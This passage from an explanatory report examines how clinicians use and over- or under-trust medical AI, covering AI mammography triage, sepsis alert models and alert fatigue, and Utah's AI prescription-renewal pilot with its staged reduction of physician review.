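Shortly before MASAI's first results appeared in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment whose findings seemed to conflict with them. In the experiment, which Sánchez describes in detail, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had prepared. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

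Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

These results are compatible with MASAI's, partly because Dratsch and colleagues compared good advice with bad advice, while MASAI compared AI support with no AI. The average harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong, as in the Pakistani trials of wrong advice. With 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' figures imply an average of about 62% correct. If only one in 100 were wrong, they would average about 79% and would hardly notice the harm.

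A real AI also makes different mistakes from an invented one. It often underrates cancers that are faint or hidden in dense tissue, which a radiologist might have missed anyway. An experimenter can attach a false suggestion to a mammogram that the radiologist would otherwise have read correctly, so each error does more damage. The outcomes measured also differ, because the experiment counted a rating as wrong if it was in the wrong category, even if the difference would not have changed what happened to the woman.

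MASAI's second reader gave some further protection for mammograms that scored 10, because two radiologists are less likely than one to dismiss a suspicious finding. When the AI wrongly gave a low score, the only protection was a single radiologist who had seen that score.

A cancer that the AI misses may be the hardest kind of error for a radiologist to correct. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports further results from the British experiment in which AI prompts made readers much worse at finding cancers that the AI had missed. When the AI marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% of the mammograms with the prompts and 21% without them. Readers seem to have been much better at rejecting a false mark than at finding a cancer that had no mark.

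Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias in MASAI, because false alarms did not increase. But false alarms can't show whether radiologists trusted low scores too much, since that would lead them to overlook cancers without raising false alarms. The scores of the detected cancers are better evidence. In earlier studies where radiologists read without the AI, 87–90% of the cancers they found would have scored 10. If MASAI's radiologists had been neglecting low-scored mammograms, that share should have been higher in MASAI, but it was 85%.

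This is only a rough check, partly because the program gave a score of 10 to fewer mammograms in MASAI than its designers had intended. A better one is under way. Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team was running the AI on the control group's mammograms to see whether radiologists had read low-risk and high-risk images differently.

### Cancers that the AI flagged and readers dismissed

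Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the AI when it is right, and they have to dismiss it often. In MASAI, they recalled only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the AI had labelled extra high risk, although they were told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. The other 400 or so women received a normal result.

Most of the women whom two radiologists cleared despite a score of 10 probably had no cancer, but some may have. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score, 10, to 45% of interval cancers on old screening mammograms. If the same share applied to MASAI's 82 interval cancers, two radiologists would have cleared about 37 of those women despite a score of 10. The true number is probably lower, because the AI's marks should have helped the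 radiologists find some of these cancers at screening. Lång's team is reviewing the interval cancers to find out which were visible.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured such dismissals directly. Using mammograms of about 45,600 women from two London screening centres, they replaced the original second reader with Google's AI and had pairs of readers settle the cases that needed arbitration. Records from the next 39 months showed which women later developed cancer.

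The AI had correctly recalled 93 women with cancer whom the pairs then cleared. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. Arbitration removed most of the AI's potential for earlier detection. The AI and the first reader had between them flagged 32.4% of all interval cancers, but only 8.8% were still flagged after arbitration, not much more than the 5.9% with two human readers.

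It would be unfair to conclude that the readers should simply have trusted the AI. For 84 of the 93 women, the researchers could compare the AI's marks with the actual position of the cancer:

| What the AI marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In 36 cases, the readers checked the areas the AI marked and correctly saw no cancer there. The AI was right to flag these women, but its marks gave the readers no usable reason to agree. The 24 cases in the first row are more troubling, although a faint mark on an old mammogram is easier to recognise as cancer once the outcome is known.

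Arbitration also prevented unnecessary worry. Based on the specificity before and after arbitration, the pairs cleared roughly 3,900 women without cancer whom the AI or the first reader would have recalled. They also cleared about 117 women with cancer, including some whom only the first human reader had flagged. That is about 33 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed, and most of those cancers would have been difficult to confirm at the time.

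Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn that this design may simply shift work from reading to arbitration, and they favour triage of the kind that MASAI used.

AI flags can be useful even when most of them are wrong. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen that kept normal double reading for 10,889 women and used the AI as an extra check afterwards. The AI flagged 1,345 mammograms that the radiologists had cleared. Human readers looked at these again, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so a second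 look with the AI's marks changed the decision.

The readers dismissed the other 1,290 flags. For just over half, they found no notable change from the woman's earlier mammograms, and for another 30% the marked area looked benign. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flagged mammograms, but still found three of the 11 cancers in those quick reviews. Nobody yet knows how many of the dismissed flags were cancers, because the three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not complete. A dismissed flag also leaves a record, which jurors may see if the woman sues.

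### Letting AI clear normal mammograms

MASAI's figures suggest an obvious next step, which is to let the AI clear low-scoring mammograms by itself. In the first part of the trial, radiologists in the AI group did 46,345 readings. About two-thirds of these were of mammograms that scored 1 to 7, and they found six of the group's 244 cancers. If the AI had cleared these mammograms alone, the programme would have avoided these readings and missed up to six more cancers, or 2.5% of those it found. It might have missed fewer, because some of the six women may have reported a symptom such as a lump, and a programme could still have recalled them without reading the image.

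AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a later trial that tested this kind of clearance on 31,301 women, using the same version of Transpara. The AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a human reader, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Every woman also had standard double reading, so nobody depended on the AI's clearance. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

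The strategy also raised recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. This increase failed the trial's non-inferiority test, although AuntMinnie calls it non-inferior. For every 1,000 women, the strategy found one more cancer and led to about seven more recalls. The gain in detection must have come from the AI's help with the mammograms it didn't clear, because clearing mammograms finds no cancers. That gain may conceal some missed cancers among the mammograms the AI cleared, so a programme needs a separate count of those to judge whether clearance is safe.

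Radiologists in Germany have already moved some way towards letting AI clear mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) found that they spent a median of 16 seconds on the 56.7% of mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on the others. Spending less time on these mammograms is sensible if the tags are reliable, but it gives radiologists less chance to catch the AI's errors.

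The financial case for going further is fairly strong in theory. In a British model, *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* (2026), replacing both human readers with AI was the most cost-effective option and saved the health service about £26 million a year. The model assumes small improvements in accuracy that may shrink in routine use. In Norway, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (2026) says that European guidelines on double reading and the EU's AI Act currently limit AI-only reading, but suggests that the Act's concept of oversight might later permit it for low-risk mammograms.

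The main practical worry is that an AI's performance can change after installation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when Google's system ran at 12 NHS sites, its scores shifted enough that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold for recall. Radiologists who read every mammogram might notice such a shift, but if the AI clears most mammograms alone, the first sign could be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms would give an earlier warning, but the sample would have to be large. At the cancer rate in MASAI's low-risk group, they would need to read about 5,000 mammograms to find one cancer.

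## Sepsis alerts: warnings that clinicians receive and do not act on

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which an infection makes the body's organs fail. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, an international treatment guideline (Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues, 2026), puts the toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Early treatment improves the odds of survival, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour of delay.

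The early signs of sepsis, such as fever and confusion, are also common among hospital patients who don't have it. Many hospitals therefore use software that monitors every patient's record and alerts staff when sepsis seems likely.

### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals, makes one of the most widely used sepsis models. It released the first version in 2018 and a second in 2022. Developers build such a model by labeling the records of past patients who had sepsis and fitting a formula that separates them from the other records. Every 15 minutes, the second version scores each patient from 0 to 100 using their age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medicines and nursing assessments. It alerts staff if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but causes more false alarms.

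The same score can mean different things in different hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another 37.

### How many alerts for one true case

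At the University of Michigan, the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity also gave 83% specificity, so 17% of patients without sepsis triggered a false alarm. About 4.1% of the patients had sepsis. Of every 1,000 patients, then, 41 had sepsis and the model flagged about 25 of them. It also flagged about 163 of the other 959. Staff would have to examine 188 patients to find 25 cases, or between seven and eight for each one. In general:

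*Patients to examine per true case = 1 + (false-alarm rate × share without sepsis) / (sensitivity × share with sepsis)*

The answer depends heavily on how common sepsis is, even if the model performs equally well everywhere:

| Patients with sepsis | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Patients to examine per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 168 | 29 |
| 4.1% | 25 | 163 | 8 |
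| 10% | 60 | 153 | 4 |

This calculation counts each patient once, but the model rescores patients all day and can flag the same person repeatedly. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. At five minutes per check, finding each case would take roughly two to three hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which substantially reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

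The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable that early without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model gave an early warning for about 42% of cases, although many of the excluded patients may have been so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert.

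The study counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated would count as not having it, so the figures can't show cases that the model and the staff both missed completely.

### What Epic's first model missed

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version before outside researchers published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

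The researchers also checked whether patients received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, 60% of the patients whom the model missed did. Combining these figures gives an approximate count of what the model and the clinicians each caught:

| | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics |
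|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 660 | 183 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,025 | 684 |

About 27% of the patients with sepsis had neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The share would have been about 23% if the model's misses had been unrelated to clinicians' delays. The model flagged only 21% of the patients whom clinicians treated late, for whom an alert could have helped most, compared with 39% of those treated in time.

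One likely reason is that the model partly relied on what doctors had already noticed. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and its developers defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024), suspects that some of the model's data reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

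Epic disputed the 2021 study, saying the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false alarms. But a lower threshold should also have caught more cases, so it can't explain the poor sensitivity. Epic also pointed to a smaller study in South Carolina that linked the model to lower mortality.

Better evidence supports the model. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports faster treatment and shorter hospital stays when staff received its alerts. It appears to cover the same randomised study of 598 emergency patients as *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. The system flagged the patient's record and also notified a pharmacist, which may have mattered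 as much as the model's accuracy.

The second version is better at identifying sepsis. At 60% sensitivity, 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the first version in the same health systems. When it caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians placed their first order suggesting that they suspected sepsis. But Wong and colleagues didn't test whether patients fared better as a result. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 still had the first.

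### TREWS and the patients who got quick responses

In 2022, researchers published more encouraging results for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 18.7% lower than when no one confirmed it in that time, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*.

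All these patients had an alert, so the comparison is between quick and slow responses to TREWS, not between having TREWS and not having it. Response times were also not randomized. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when a patient has textbook sepsis but hesitate when heart failure or cancer could explain the same signs, and these less clear-cut patients may be more likely to die however fast the response. Well-staffed wards may also respond to alerts sooner and give better care in other ways.

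A hypothetical example shows how prompt confirmation of an alert could appear to reduce deaths even if it had no effect. Suppose 100 patients have typical sepsis and 10% of them die, another 100 have a confusing illness and 20% die, and the speed of the response makes no difference. If staff promptly confirm 80 of the typical cases and 40 of the confusing ones, mortality will be 13.3% among the promptly confirmed cases and 17.5% among the rest, a relative difference of 24%.

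Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the record, but not for a doctor's sense that a case is odd or for how busy the ward was. Staff may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which could make quick responses look less effective than they are. The TREWS result is good evidence that clinicians will respond to a sepsis alert, but weaker evidence that their quick responses saved lives.

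### What the trials found

Most research on sepsis alerts measures only their accuracy. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) measured patient outcomes or care after a hospital switched on the alerts.

In one of the three, a randomised trial in a Thai emergency department, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46, and hospitals that are already quick have little to gain from an alert. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, saving four minutes would lower it by about 0.3%, far too little for a trial of 574 patients to detect.

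The largest recent trial, SCREEN (2025), tested a simple rule instead of a learned model. The software raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Wards in five Saudi hospitals switched from hidden to visible alerts in a random order. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of 29,442 patients with visible alerts died in hospital, as did 3.1% of 30,613 with hidden alerts. After adjustment, however, mortality was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

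The adjustment matters so much because the COVID-19 pandemic began during the trial, while wards were moving from hidden to visible alerts. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the hidden-alert group. Equal death rates in a sicker group could well conceal a benefit, but the estimate of its size depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic. Visible alerts also came with more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more new dialysis and more *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Extra treatment may have caused some of these problems.

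The 2026 sepsis guideline recommends other screening tools over the rule used in SCREEN because that rule misses more cases (NEJM Clinician, *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines*). The guideline still strongly recommends that hospitals screen high-risk patients (epocrates, *Sepsis care gets sharper—and more selective—in major 2026 guideline update*, 2026).

Hospitals can also change who has to respond. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a hospital alert, based on Epic's general model of patient deterioration, that calls the rapid response team automatically, so ward staff don't have to decide whether to call. The system was associated with lower mortality, but other changes could have contributed.

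Another approach gives staff quick feedback on their sepsis care. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which an LLM measured in near real time whether care met a US government standard. HospiMedica's *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence* (2026) reports that adherence improved.

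### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after receiving too many that are false or unimportant. Karin Molander, an emergency physician, told Scientific American in 2022 that many sepsis programs raise so many false alarms that "providers are turning off that alert without even acknowledging it".

Response rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things as a response. In the randomised trial *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, software paged clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of not getting the recommended treatment within three hours.

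| System | What counted as a response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Most alert systems, according to the TREWS researchers | Responding to the alert | 6–45% |
| TREWS | A clinician evaluated the alert | Almost 90% |
| SCREEN | A nurse acknowledged the alert | 73% |
| Paging trial | Clinicians placed all the recommended orders | 29.6% |

Acknowledging an alert is much easier than acting on it. In SCREEN, only 14% of patients with a visible alert had a lactate test within 12 hours, which helps show how severe sepsis is. In the paging trial, clinicians placed the full set of orders for 21.1% of patients even when no page was sent, so the pages changed care for about one patient in 12. With pages, 8.4% of patients died, compared with 8.3% without, though a trial of 1,377 patients could easily miss a modest benefit.

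Low response rates can undo the benefit of an accurate model. If a model flags 60% of sepsis cases and staff respond to 45% of its alerts, only 27% of cases get both an alert and a response. At a 6% response rate, fewer than 4% do. These figures assume staff are equally likely to ignore true and false alerts. That is probably too pessimistic, since staff can look at the patient.

A dismissal may also be correct. A doctor who has already started antibiotics has no reason to act on a sepsis alert, and most flagged patients don't have sepsis. To tell good judgement from fatigue, a hospital would need to know how many true alerts staff dismissed for patients they weren't already treating. Reserving interruptions for the most serious warnings, as AI Consult does with its red pop-ups, may help reduce that number.

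### Using an AI less as the shift goes on

Doctors can also neglect a tool that never interrupts them. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several LLMs, in a busy emergency department. The study followed 1,138 patients in two units, one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the share of doctors using the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

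Doctors also used the software less as their shifts went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour at work (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If 60% of doctors would open it at the start of a shift and the odds kept falling at that rate, about 29% would open it after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but his figures don't separate it from a growing workload. The decline over four weeks could also reflect fading novelty, or doctors learning which cases the tool helped with. The odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

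If tired doctors make more mistakes, a second opinion would be most useful just when they stop consulting the AI. Making the check automatic, as Penda did, would prevent this, but an emergency department that did so would have to avoid causing alert fatigue.

### The dialysis patient

Staff can also follow an alert too readily. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman who had arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who coordinates the other nurses, told nurse Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

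Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so her body might not clear the extra fluid, which could end up in her lungs. He explained this, but the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This account comes mainly from Hart. The hospital said it couldn't comment on a specific case, and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its teams' judgement. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* therefore describes the events as reported rather than established.

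The alert may have been right, since nothing in the story rules out sepsis. The danger came from a standard treatment that didn't suit this patient. The episode could therefore count as a success in a study of the model's accuracy. To catch this kind of error, somebody has to check the treatment as well as the prediction.

Halamka and Cerrato, in *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?*, retell the case and say that the Mayo Clinic bars complex AI from influencing urgent decisions unless qualified staff review its output first. The rule is sensible, but it might not have helped here, because a qualified nurse did come between the alert and the patient and treated the alert as an order. Time pressure makes this more likely, and is one reason US device law treats time-critical alerts differently from other advice.

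Hart had the decisive information but couldn't change the treatment himself, and the physician who could got involved only by chance. A safer arrangement would let any nurse pause a protocol and immediately call a named physician to decide. Some objections will be wrong, and a pause could harm patients with sepsis who urgently need fluids. But a short call would usually delay treatment by only minutes, and the hospital could record how often the objections were right.

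Nurses are often better placed than physicians to make the first check of an alert. UC San Diego sends sepsis alerts from its emergency department to nurses, who decide whether the physician needs to know immediately. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* explains that each nurse there has at most four patients, while an emergency physician may have more than a dozen. Nurses also notice signs that aren't in the record, such as how a patient's skin looks or how hard she is to wake.

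At UC Davis, nurses tested a wearable sensor called BioButton that sent alerts about changes in patients' vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses recognized serious illness much sooner than the device did. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying that it offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

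## Utah's prescription renewals and the case for AI without physician review

Sepsis software only warns clinicians, who decide whether to treat the patient. Utah is testing an AI whose own decision could send medicine to a patient. In a pilot that began in January 2026, an AI from the health-technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term drugs. Physicians have so far had to approve every renewal, but the plan is to relax their review in stages until they check only a sample. Laws don't technically let an AI handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so Utah officials waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

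### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms under which Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions. Although the title says "draft", the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The AI may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. The list includes blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and some blood thinners. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

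The patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software checks it against Surescripts, a network with records of filled prescriptions. The patient then answers the AI's questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. If the AI clears the patient for a renewal, the prescription can go to the pharmacy. Medical Economics (2026) reports a $4 fee and a free video visit for patients the AI doesn't clear.

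The AI must pass a case to a physician if Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, the case falls outside guidelines, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals approved and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints. It must also report harm to patients, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware", so the reports may omit a patient who ends up in hospital with a bleed and never tells Doctronic.

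The agreement preserves patients' right to sue but doesn't require insurance. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

### From every renewal to a sample

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
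| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In phase one, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Phase two is already autonomous use, because the patient may have taken the drug before a physician reviews the case. A physician who finds a mistake at that point can still phone the patient, which is enough for many errors but not for those that cause harm within days.

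The early phases are too small to reveal rare errors reliably. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000. The chance that no such mistake occurs among the first 250 patients is 0.999^250, or about 78%. After 1,250 patients it is still about 29%. In phase three, any given mistake would have only a 5–10% chance of being reviewed by a physician.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter in its later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to reach a physician agreement rate of more than 98% in the first phase and more than 99% in the second.

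### The first five months

Doctronic's early results would not have met Legion's standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The table converts these percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

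| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | about 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | about 22 |
| AI passed the case on, physician agreed it should | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. This second review could overturn an objection but could not catch a renewal that the first physician had approved by mistake. To measure how often physicians agree, the state would also need second opinions on some of the approved renewals.

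The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about black stools, renewing a patient's blood thinner could look safe to both the AI and the physician. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the AI asks the right questions.

Other early signs were mildly reassuring. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and the physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". But outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

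Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. That could mean few patients had used it, or that the state did not want to relax the reviews quickly.

### Why renewing is easier than diagnosing

When a patient asks for a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it without serious trouble. The AI mainly has to find out whether anything has changed. It can work through a fairly short list of questions for each drug, whereas a doctor assessing new back pain has to think of diseases nobody has mentioned.

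Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, points out that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. Doctors often handle renewal requests as unpaid work, and some patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor.

Refusing a renewal can also do harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Only some of those patients failed to get a renewal, so an AI could prevent at most a fraction of the deaths. But the estimate helps explain why the 87 overcautious referrals in the table matter.

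The memorandum also questions how careful ordinary renewals are. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record. These comparisons are fair, but the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and can at least see them.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that renewals are not routine because each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. State officials refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board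 Concerns*, 2026). That answers the board's concern about phase one but not about the later phases.

Utah has since gone beyond renewals. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that an AI from Nolla Health may now write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state approved two other pilots at the same time, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans. Acne is a relatively safe condition to start with, but when the AI writes a first prescription instead of a renewal, it can't rely on an earlier clinician's diagnosis.

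### Warning signs that a renewal check can miss

Some harmful drug effects cause no symptoms, so asking the patient may not reveal them. Spironolactone, a heart and blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list, can raise potassium to a dangerous level in someone whose kidneys are failing, yet the patient may feel well and truthfully report no side effects. The AI is supposed to ask whether patients have had the necessary blood tests, but a patient may not remember the result or may never have known it.

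The state's memorandum lists other facts that a full health record might contain and a dispensing record would not:

- a falling blood pressure or slow heartbeat, which may mean that the dose is now too high
- a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant
- a pregnancy in someone whose drug can harm a fetus
- a hospital's decision to stop a drug that still looks active in pharmacy records

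A well-chosen question could uncover some of these. Legion's AI must refer pregnant patients to a clinician, but the eight steps of Doctronic's assessment don't mention pregnancy, so it may be caught only if the patient brings it up when asked about recent medical events. Blood pressure, however, has to be measured. Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can take a reading before renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, but the AI can't.

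The memorandum discussed requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or hold a video visit before any renewal. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to agree to one of these steps and record why they decline, because a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

The office also argued that records would add little safety because the list already leaves out the drugs for which they matter most. This is not very convincing, since the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memorandum itself gives as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests matter.

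The proposals for riskier drugs are better. The office wanted Doctronic to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about unusual bruising, black stools, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also need to see a physician after about 90 days, have a review twice a year after that, and keep current blood tests on file. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides, reports that the state has since removed one drug, improved the requirements on health records, clarified the process for certain drugs and begun an outside evaluation.

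Physician review in phase one catches some doubtful renewals. When the first reviewer didn't immediately agree to a renewal, they often wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. But a second physician judged that about two-thirds of those renewals could go ahead anyway. Removing the first review would therefore spare some patients a needless delay and let a smaller number of doubtful renewals through.

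### The argument for removing case-by-case review

Supporters of autonomous AI don't have to claim that it never makes mistakes. Their argument is roughly this:

1. On some tasks, AI alone does better than physicians who use AI.
2. Physicians who review an AI's answers change some right ones to wrong ones.
3. Review takes up time that physicians could spend on other patients.
4. Therefore, requiring a physician to review every case can lower the overall quality of care.

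The best-known early evidence for the first premise is a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores for diagnostic reasoning on written cases. Physicians who could consult the model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians using ordinary resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

This trial is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 is long out of date, and in the later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians working with a specially prompted version scored within a few points of the AI alone. The 2024 trial also tested physicians who could consult an AI when they liked, rather than physicians who reviewed its finished work.

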